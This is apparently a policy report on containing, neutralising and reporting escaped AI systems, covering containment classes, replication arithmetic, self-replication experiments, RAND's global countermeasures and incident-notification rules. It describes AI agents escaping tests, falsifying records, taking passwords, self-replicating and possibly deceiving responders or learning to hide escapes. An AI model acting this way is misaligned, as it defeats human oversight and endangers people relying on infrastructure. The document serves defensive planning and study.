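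Gruetzemacher thinks the measures should depend on the cause. An accidental loss of control might involve many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly, much as trading programs can cause a sudden market crash. For such cases he recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically disconnect the systems until people have found the fault. Similarly, stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. A circuit-breaker should be easy to reset, and if it breaks, the systems should stay disconnected.

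In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control. One proposal is to respond with escalating measures, which people authorise one step at a time, with more senior approval for each step. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because an adversary could exploit a quick reset.

He also sorts containment measures into three classes of severity.

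| Class | How far the measures go | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | A developer shuts down an agent that has been spreading malware from a single data centre |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Authorities shut down several cloud regions and divide up networks to stop a system that has spread across them |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | A government cuts the power supply to stop a deeply entrenched system that is about to disempower humanity |

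He considers a measure justified when the incident would do at least roughly as much damage as the measure. Class 2 could endanger billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water, so he reserves it for the most extreme cases. It would need very reliable verification, which he admits responders may not be able to get quickly.

The scheme helps match a response to a danger, but some escapes don't fit neatly into one class. If the imagined agent runs on three rented servers in three countries, Class 0 seems right because suspending them causes almost no harm, but the response involves three data centres and perhaps three governments. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to need restrictions on just two or three data centres, and concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear.

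Responders may also find it hard to tell an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to do so during detection. The agents at OpenAI in July were mainly trying to do well in a test, so responders might have chosen a circuit-breaker that is easy to reset. OpenAI did something like this when it rebuilt a server and restarted the tests between 5 and 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Responders should probably treat any agent that works around barriers as adversarial until they know more, whatever its aim.

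Somani and colleagues regard ordinary cyber defences, such as firewalls, malware detection and monitoring of individual devices, as essential but possibly insufficient. Malware detection works best on programs or behaviour that people have seen before, but an agent can write new programs and change its methods when one fails. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control over substantial resources before anyone notices. An agent with money and many accounts could replace a suspended server within minutes.

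Unlike most malware, large models need expensive chips and a lot of memory, so it is hard to run one unnoticed on an office computer.

### How quickly must responders remove the copies?

A simple model can illustrate the problem responders would face. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how fast an escaped AI system would spread or how many copies responders could find.

Ten copies that double every 12 hours go through five doublings in two and a half days:

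$$10 \times 2^5 = 320$$

Suppose responders then remove copies in rounds. Between rounds the surviving copies multiply by $g$, and each round removes a share $r$ of them. The number left after one round is $g(1-r)$ times the number left after the previous round, so it falls only if

$$g(1-r) < 1$$

If the copies double every 12 hours and responders carry out one round of removals a day, $g$ is 4. Responders must then remove more than 75% of the copies in each round.

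| Share removed each day | Copies left after a week, starting from 320 | Time until less than one copy is left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 1,150 | Never |
| 80% | 67 | 26 days |
| 90% | Less than one | 7 days |

If a team removes 70% of the copies a day, their number still grows. If it removed 70% every 12 hours, $g$ would be only 2, and the copies would be gone in about six days. Starting early also helps, because responders who remove 90% a day need three days to eliminate the original ten copies and seven to eliminate 320.

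The speed of copying matters just as much. If copies doubled every three days, in line with the slower spread that Anthropic's researchers expect for small models, $g$ would be about 1.26 for daily rounds, and removing 21% of copies a day would be enough to stop the growth.

Available hardware limits the number of copies. A large model may need a server with several specialised chips, and an agent can rent or hack only so many of these servers. Suppose the limit is 500 machines and responders remove 70% of the copies each day. The number of copies climbs to 500, falls to 150, and climbs back to 500 the next day.

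The ceiling limits the damage but doesn't eliminate the agent. Responders can lower the ceiling by repairing the flaw that let the agent in and blocking the accounts it uses to rent servers. If only 100 machines remain available, 30 copies survive each round instead of 150. It is therefore a mistake to delete a copy and leave its machine open to another.

The model also treats every copy as equally easy to find, which is too optimistic. In an example without the hardware limit, 300 of the 320 copies are easy to find and 20 are well hidden. Each day responders remove 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hidden ones, and new copies are as well hidden as the ones that made them. On the first day responders remove 91% of all copies, and the total falls to 116 after the remaining copies replicate. On the second day it rises to 169, almost all of them hidden. Officials could relax after good early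 results, just as the remaining copies become harder to find.

### Neutralisation before containment ends

Gruetzemacher insists on neutralising the system before lifting containment, because any remaining copies could multiply again. Suppose that network blocks have stopped all copying, and responders have reduced the 320 copies to three. If officials then lift the blocks because they are costing businesses too much, the three copies will become 384 in three and a half days at the old rate of doubling.

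They may even be worse off. He points out that a restarted system could have learned from its failed attempt. The public may also be less willing to accept a second shutdown if the first seemed to have worked.

After an accident, neutralising the AI systems can be as simple as turning off the mechanism that let them coordinate. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions until responders have checked them. An adversarial system is much harder to neutralise because it may have left dormant copies, and any copy still running inside the contained area could try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. Gruetzemacher considers whether specialised AI programs could hunt it down, but regards such tools as hypothetical.

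Removing the model also leaves its passwords and programs behind. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to revoke credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the environments it compromised, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. But operators can revoke only the credentials they control, as the TechRadar piece notes. A victim has to cancel its own access tokens and look for anything else the agent left, such as altered code, newly connected apps or notes meant for other agents. To do that, the victim needs the operator's records of where the agent went.

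Nobody can prove that no copy remains, but repeated searches can make a remaining copy unlikely. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that one copy is left, and a search would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%, and after a second, independent search finds nothing, to about 1%. But if the copy is so well hidden that each search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41% after one empty search and 33% after the second. Officials should therefore ask how often the searches find dormant copies, which responders could test by hiding harmless ones.

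If doubt remains, governments could keep some restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher considers replacement the surest method, but thinks governments would be unlikely to choose it unless the damage had approached an existential scale.

### Recovery

Before restarting its agents, an operator should rebuild the system from versions known to be clean and repair the weaknesses the agent used. The three agencies also recommend replaying the incident to see whether the improved barriers would have caught it. Senior leaders should then approve the restart and record the remaining risk. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities in filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute. Such a database could help other companies fix the same weaknesses.

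An escape during training poses a further danger, because training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. If an agent scored well by breaking out, continuing the same run could teach the model to break out again. Penalising only the escapes that the operator's monitor detects could teach the model to hide them. The agencies therefore advise operators to design a "training-safe recovery" that avoids teaching either behaviour.

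OpenAI seems to have taken a similar precaution after the breach of 20 September. It said it would not resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with further alignment measures and tests. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

Investigators need records of the incident, and the agencies want operators to preserve model weights, reasoning and even attempted actions that the system blocked. These records can contain private information, and participants at NIST's workshop noted the tension between keeping them and protecting sensitive data. Operators could decide in advance who may see the records and when to delete them, so that lawyers don't have to negotiate this during an emergency.

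Recovery from Class 1 or Class 2 measures would take far more than restarting one company's models. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that the damage would grow the longer neutralisation took. Hospitals and food distributors would need ways to work without normal networks while technicians searched for the last copies of the AI system.

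## What could be done if copies were already running worldwide?

Removing copies one machine at a time works only if responders can find them faster than they multiply. Once copies are running in dozens of countries, some on machines whose owners nobody can reach, governments might look for measures that act everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three for RAND: using another AI to hunt the system, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

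### How close are present systems to surviving on their own?

Nobody has reported an AI system spreading across the open internet by itself, but models are getting better at the steps involved. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes AI agents copying a model onto other computers in a test network. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract passwords, and start the model on the new machine, along with its instructions and its harness (the software that lets a model use tools). The new copy could then attack the next machine.

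Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model running on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of a Qwen model, not their own, which their developers keep on company servers. So even if a company guarded its best model's weights perfectly, that model could still spread copies of a different one.

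The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that the researchers had planted the flaws. He also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every break-in would expose an agent. His second objection is weaker for small models. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, and a one-gigabit connection can send that in under two minutes.

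The planted flaws matter more. Suppose each copy attacks $n$ machines before someone removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$. The copies multiply if

$$n \times p > 1$$

At a success rate of 33%, four attacks per copy would be enough. But if only one machine in a hundred had a usable flaw, the success rate would drop to 0.33% and each copy would need about 300 attacks. A program can easily try 300 machines, though each attempt is another chance for someone to notice it.

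In its experiments of October 2026, Anthropic ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The boxes cost about $55 each, or around $825 in total, and cheap household devices like these usually have poor security. In a separate experiment on a controlled virtual network, one model directed the spread of another to eight machines in four of five tests, as Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports.

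Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to study the July attack, completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, according to WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026). Small replicators that carry their own weights might follow soon after. But success in a simplified test would not guarantee success on the real internet, and Anthropic says no fully autonomous replicator exists today, as Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports.

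According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood was not zero but that nobody yet knew what it was.

A model spread over fifteen TV boxes would also be slow and fairly weak. Gruetzemacher puts swarms of such agents in a separate category, as they are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread. Vermeer describes a far more dangerous system, deeply integrated with key infrastructure and able to keep running without human maintenance, and none of these tests showed anything close to it.

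### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Qwen3.6-27B, GLM-5.2 and the Google model on the TV boxes are open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw them by switching off servers, as a company can with a closed model. A developer can delete the file from its website, but thousands of people may already have downloaded it, and their copies run without any contact with the developer.

Governments could order websites to remove the model file and cloud companies to scan for it. But a scan for exact matches would miss every copy that someone had compressed or retrained, because changing a single number gives the file a different digital fingerprint. Most people with copies would have been using the model lawfully, and some would live in countries that ignored the order.

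Neutralisation can't guarantee that the model stays shut down. Even if responders deleted every copy that an escaped agent had started, the same weights would remain on other people's disks, and somebody could run them again. A small program left behind by the agent could also download the weights from any site that still offered them and restart the model. The download would look like ordinary use.

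### An AI that hunts the system

Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. One is to release programs that spread from computer to computer as the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto every machine they could enter and run useless calculations there, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on each machine and delete it.

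Either tool would break into computers without their owners' consent, and digital vermin would slow down a hospital's records system as readily as they would slow down the rogue AI. Engineers could build in a kill switch to remove the vermin after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. Without one, the vermin could become a lasting problem.

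A hunter AI may need as much independence as the adaptable rogue AI it is trying to defeat, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Restrictions that kept it obedient might make it too weak to win. It would have a large advantage in computing power, though, because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on hacked devices.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralisation, because they don't immediately cut off the computers, networks and power that the rogue AI needs. That seems the better use, since hunting down the copies would be easier if other measures had already stopped them from spreading.

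### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a shutdown would be to keep copies from spreading further or coordinating with each other. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a shutdown, which governments could combine.

One option is to disrupt internet routing. The internet is made up of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect such an unusual change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it controlled.

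The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers store the same records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail after the root servers were shut down. If the AI's copies doubled every 12 hours, there would be four times as many by then, and an AI that had saved the numerical addresses wouldn't need the names.

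Governments could also physically disconnect internet equipment. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private lines would still carry some. Cutting off everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he thinks it could not be done quickly enough to help.

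Shutting down the internet could easily do more damage to people than to the AI. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and responders all rely on it. A shutdown would at best contain the copies, and teams would then have to coordinate the search for them without the internet. Gruetzemacher notes that partial disruption is still possible, though copies would probably keep spreading. Even slowing them down would make them easier to remove.

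### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon could be exploded high above the Earth to try to wreck the computers and other electronics on which the AI depends. The explosion would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and the fast first part of the pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits. When this part reached its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy the small components attached to it.

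Each explosion would produce a field of more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates how many would be needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

$$\frac{10\% \times 150\ \text{million km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150$$

The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

Buildings weaken an electromagnetic pulse; a windowless one with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Probably only a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. Long power lines pick up much more energy than short wires, so the surrounding region might lose electricity while the AI kept running in a shielded building with its own generators. The outage would then cripple the systems people needed to fight the AI.

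The pulse could also lead to nuclear war. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding over their territory, and without prior communication this would look like the start of an attack. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to those instead.

He suggests combining the measures, starting with AI tools, then an internet shutdown, with the nuclear option as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter program has to travel over the same networks that a shutdown would close. He thinks even all three together might not be enough.

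### A rogue AI or a hostile state?

Before a government uses any of these measures, it needs to know what has attacked it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025 with a different group of 11 to 14 people each time. They played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

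In the first part of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack struck robots, drones, autonomous vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

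The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflict, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

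Technical evidence may not quickly show whether a state directed an attack or a rogue agent acted alone. An internet address identifies the machine that sent the attack, but a rogue agent could be using hacked servers in China, and Chinese intelligence could be directing agents on hacked servers elsewhere. A state caught attacking could claim that its agents had escaped, and a state whose agents really had escaped might not be believed. In July 2026, Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until nine days after the break-in began, even though the operator was willing to tell it.

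The exercise gave participants the answer after a week, so it did not test how they would have found it. They did identify some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, disconnecting suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An agency could prepare such steps in advance and take them while investigators were still arguing about the cause.

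Participants also found that they lacked many of the means to respond:

- **Selective shutdown.** They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, but didn't know which these were or whether the government could do it. Many robots might also come from foreign manufacturers.
- **Analysis of AI models.** The government needed to study a captured model quickly and work out who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies.
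- **Communications and backups.** The agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, as well as the systems behind finance, food and health care.
- **A counterattack.** Ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise report, considers a poor option.
- **Plans.** Participants wanted procedures for working with other countries, including a channel to China set up beforehand.

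In two of the runs, they also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

These wishes come from a short discussion, and nobody tested whether the missing tools would have stopped the agents. Smith and colleagues propose further runs in which participants might have some of those tools, such as rapid attribution. Those runs would be a better guide to what governments should buy.

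### Prevention or hardening?

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. Vermeer concludes that if nobody has a good way to end such a crisis, preventing it is imperative.

The case for prevention is that responses do more harm as the system spreads. Suspending a few known servers does almost no harm, whereas the measures with the widest reach would do enormous harm and might still miss some copies. Money spent on isolation or safety research before an escape could therefore achieve much more than the same amount spent on a worldwide response.

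That is a good reason to spend heavily on prevention, but not to spend only on prevention. Vermeer's pessimism is about drastic measures that one country might take alone and at short notice. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. He also thinks planning with other countries in advance could allow rapid local and national responses, which would do less damage than a single global one.

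Gruetzemacher replies that hardening infrastructure can turn an "impossible" case into an "extremely costly" one. He would start by assuming that the AI has already escaped and listing everything that must remain true for people to regain control. Engineers would then try to secure each item using physical or mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system cannot get around. For example, robots would need regular authorisation, and manufacturers would build this requirement into the hardware so that software could not override it. Restarting a power station after an emergency shutdown would require more than one person to authenticate physically.

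A simple calculation shows why pessimism about recovery does not count against hardening. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system spreads worldwide and a 90% chance that people could not recover if it did. The chance of a permanent loss of control is then

$$1\% \times 90\% = 0.9\%$$

Halving either number reduces the result to 0.45%. It makes sense to reduce whichever is easier, and the easiest improvements may well include some reduction in both.

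Hardening also helps where AI companies' precautions do little, such as when someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Confining an AI system at its source does not protect against open-source AI or against people who use AI to seize power. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against both.

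Such defences may not be achievable, though. Gruetzemacher admits that listing everything that needs protecting would take experts a large and continuing effort, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. A capable system might need only one overlooked weakness to get past them, and many of the measures would do little unless countries adopted them worldwide. Rebuilding robots and power stations would probably take years, whereas Anthropic's forecast for small models is months.

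Household devices are a more practical place to begin. Manufacturers could ship them with unique passwords and automatic security updates, and internet providers could disconnect any that have been taken over. Halving the share of machines with a usable flaw would double the number of attacks each copy needs to replace itself. These measures would also hinder ordinary criminals, so they would be worth paying for even if no AI system ever escaped.

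## Would the threat of penalties delay the warning?

If the number of copies of an escaped agent doubled every 12 hours, ten copies would become more than 10,000 in five days. Responders need an early warning, and the operator or the host state's government is most likely to notice first. A sanctions regime would punish those same parties. An operator that calls for help supplies evidence that could be used to fine it, and a government that does so may face inspections or trade restrictions.

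People in a similar position have hidden incidents. In November 2016, hackers told the ride-hailing company Uber that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had the company pay the hackers $100,000 for a promise of silence, and the public learned of the theft a year later. In 2022, a US jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. The investigation probably delayed the warning, and the conviction punished the concealment rather than the breach. OpenAI's 83-day delay in warning Australia is weaker evidence, since the company said it wanted to establish the facts first.

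The operator's choice resembles the earlier condition for punishment. Let $F$ be the penalty that follows a report, $S$ the penalty if the operator stays silent and others find out, and $q$ the chance that they do. An operator that cares only about penalties will report when

$$q \times S > F$$

If a report leads to a fine of €100 million and others would discover the escape 40% of the time, the penalty for silence must exceed €250 million. If they would discover it only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed €1 billion. Governments can raise the penalty for silence ($S$), raise the chance of discovery ($q$) or lower the fine that follows a report ($F$), and they have tried all three in other fields.

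### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no other country. On Monday morning radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials worked out that the fallout had come from the east. The Soviet government published a statement of a few sentences that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

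No treaty threatened the Soviet Union with a penalty for the Chernobyl accident, so sanctions can't explain its delay in warning other countries. The Soviet government usually kept industrial disasters secret, and lower-ranking people had reason to fear blame. The plant's director reported radiation levels far below the real ones, partly because his instruments could not read any higher, and he later went to prison. Even if states promised each other complete immunity over AI incidents, they could still get no warning if the engineers who notice a problem are afraid to tell their managers.

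Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Article 2 requires a state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect, and to tell them what happened, when and where. Other articles require each state to share further details, such as the likely cause and the weather, and to keep a contact point open at all hours. Article 1 also covers accidents that are likely to release radiation, so the duty can arise before any harm. But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

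It also leaves the state where the accident happened to judge first whether the release could matter for another country's safety. In autumn 2017, European countries learned of a cloud of radioactive ruthenium only when their own monitoring stations detected it. Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues (2019), writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no state ever declared an accident. The duty may not have applied, because the amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone.

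Radioactive dust crosses borders and anyone with the right air filter can detect it, so $q$ is high for a large nuclear accident. By contrast, an escaped agent's network traffic may look like ordinary traffic, so a notification treaty for AI would depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does.

### Omicron and the health regulations

The International Health Regulations of 2005 set a stricter deadline, requiring a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notice. For other events, officials answer four questions and must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes. One question is whether the event is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade, so officials deciding whether to report have to consider how much an honest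 report may hurt their country.

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, soon named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region from 29 November. Dutch health officials then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. In January 2022 the WHO's emergency committee advised governments to lift or ease such bans, which had failed to stop the variant from spreading.

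Governments imposed the travel bans to keep a virus out rather than to punish South Africa, so the bans were not sanctions in the strict sense, but South Africa still lost money and visitors. A similar conflict could arise after an AI escape, when other states might block network traffic from the country that raised the alarm. Even an AI agreement that waived every fine would not prevent that harm. To limit such harm, the health regulations require governments to use no harsher measures than they need and to explain serious restrictions to the WHO within 48 hours, but they provide no means of enforcing these requirements.

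It is hard to know how many outbreaks governments have concealed for fear of such bans, because successfully hidden outbreaks don't appear in the statistics. Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan (2011) modelled a government's choice whether to report in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. They found that restrictions imposed after a report discourage reporting, but that restrictions on countries suspected of hiding an outbreak can encourage it. A country that stays silent then also risks losing trade, so it has less to gain by hiding an outbreak.

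### Protected reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a hill, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a mistake from another source, it can record a violation but will usually waive the fine or suspension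 for a pilot who reported the mistake within ten days. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

Better evidence that protection raises reporting comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001. The new law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, punished those who didn't, and gave immunity to those who reported within 72 hours. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law introduced the requirement and the immunity together, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from immunity. Controllers may also have reported smaller matters than before. Still, a jump of that size suggests that many incidents had gone unreported.

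The comparison with AI is imperfect because aviation reports come mostly from individual pilots and controllers describing their own mistakes, while a large AI developer would probably ask its lawyers before reporting anything. The closest equivalent would be to protect the engineers who first see the evidence. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose worried employees don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors based inside the companies. These measures would raise $q$ because the company would no longer be the only source of a warning.

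### Penalising silence

The Danish law both lowered the penalty for reporting and raised the penalty for silence. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine for an escape if the operator reported it within hours, and impose a large fine if the operator concealed it. The operator would still lose customers and face lawsuits. Suppose news of an escape would cost an operator €60 million in business however the news came out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would have to exceed €540 million to make reporting cheaper on average, even with the fine waived.

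The waiver also needs to protect the report itself. A regulator could promise not to punish an operator based on the operator's own report, while remaining free to use evidence from victims, cloud companies or ordinary inspections. The protection should include activity logs and model records that the operator hands over during the response, since responders need these most and they are also the most incriminating. Lawyers would argue about which evidence the regulator could have found without the report, but they can do that after responders have contained the agent.

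Aviation law also separates the people who investigate from those who punish. Annex 13 to the international civil aviation convention makes prevention, not blame, the purpose of an accident investigation, and requires states to keep it apart from legal proceedings. The European AI Act does not separate these roles for the most powerful models, because the European Commission receives incident reports through its AI Office and also imposes the fines. An operator will know this when deciding how much to reveal in the first few hours. A separate incident centre could take the first call, pass technical details to responders, and give the Commission only what the law allowed.

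### When the operator was reckless

A company that cut corners on isolation could avoid punishment by promptly reporting an escape. This protection would weaken the incentive to prevent escapes. Victims might also find it outrageous, especially if the company had ignored its own engineers.

Aviation rules deal with this by excluding the worst conduct from protection. The FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate violations, or for a pilot whom it has found in violation within the previous five years. A European Union regulation of 2014 protects people who report safety problems, but not in cases of wilful misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". Neither system prevents injured people from suing for damages. An AI rule could copy these limits, and inspectors could still fine companies for poor isolation found on routine visits.

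However, an exception for gross negligence gives the most reckless operators the most reason to keep quiet, and their agents may well be among the most dangerous. An operator that switched off an alarm and then lost control of an agent can't know whether a court will later call its conduct grossly negligent. In competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid the whole fine, even though the offence was deliberate, and the other members are still fined. Several parties may know about an AI escape, such as the developer, an outside tester and a cloud company. If only the first to report received full protection, each would have a reason to report before the others did. A reckless operator that reported first might still be fined, as long as the fine was far smaller than the fine for staying silent.

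### What should trigger a notice?

An operator can't report every odd action by an agent, and a foreign government that received so many reports would soon stop reading them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for judging how serious the evidence is. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed signs that a threat is approaching. The seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The scale has five warning levels above Level 0, which is normal operation. The right-hand column of the table suggests a notice for each level, but the institute itself does not assign notices.

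| Level | Evidence | A notice that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere | None |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Shared research findings |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign | Confidential report to the national regulator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Regulators inform their counterparts abroad |
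| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm | Urgent international warning |
| 5 | Controls have failed and corrections do not work, with harm on a large scale | Call for help through every channel |

A first notice at Level 5 would come too late to be much use. The scale also works better for following a trend than for classifying a single emergency. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they falsified records, took passwords and harmed another company, which suggests Level 4. A regulator that waited for a pattern of incidents would lose the best chance to stop an agent that had just copied its weights out of a laboratory.

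Some events should therefore require a notice whatever the level. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short list of them, modelled on the list of diseases that governments must always report. The list includes the theft or escape of model weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper argues for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. An escape meets all three conditions, including the last, because the operator sees the weights leave but not what the copies do afterwards.

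Existing laws mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. As Gomez and colleagues point out, California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act also generally require harm. SB 53 does require a report without proof of harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. The code of practice under the EU Act goes further and calls for companies to report a model that copies out its own weights, but it allows them up to five days, long enough for the copies in the opening example to multiply about a thousandfold.

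Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten documented incidents. The criteria led them to escalate five, including a state-sponsored cyberattack, and to put an agent with misaligned goals in the middle category, "alert", which means sharing information but not organising an international response. They discarded a case in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. Because they were testing criteria they had designed themselves, the test is better at revealing gaps than at proving that the criteria work.

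When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. Under the health regulations, the period starts once a government has assessed the event, so a slow assessment postpones the duty to report. An AI rule could start it when the operator has a reasonable suspicion, and accept a first notice of a few lines. A proposal for US–China *Incident reporting* would require a summary within 48 hours, covering the model, the type of failure, whether it had been contained, its effects and the next steps. An agent that doubled in number every 12 hours would multiply sixteenfold in that time, so the first notice should come much sooner.

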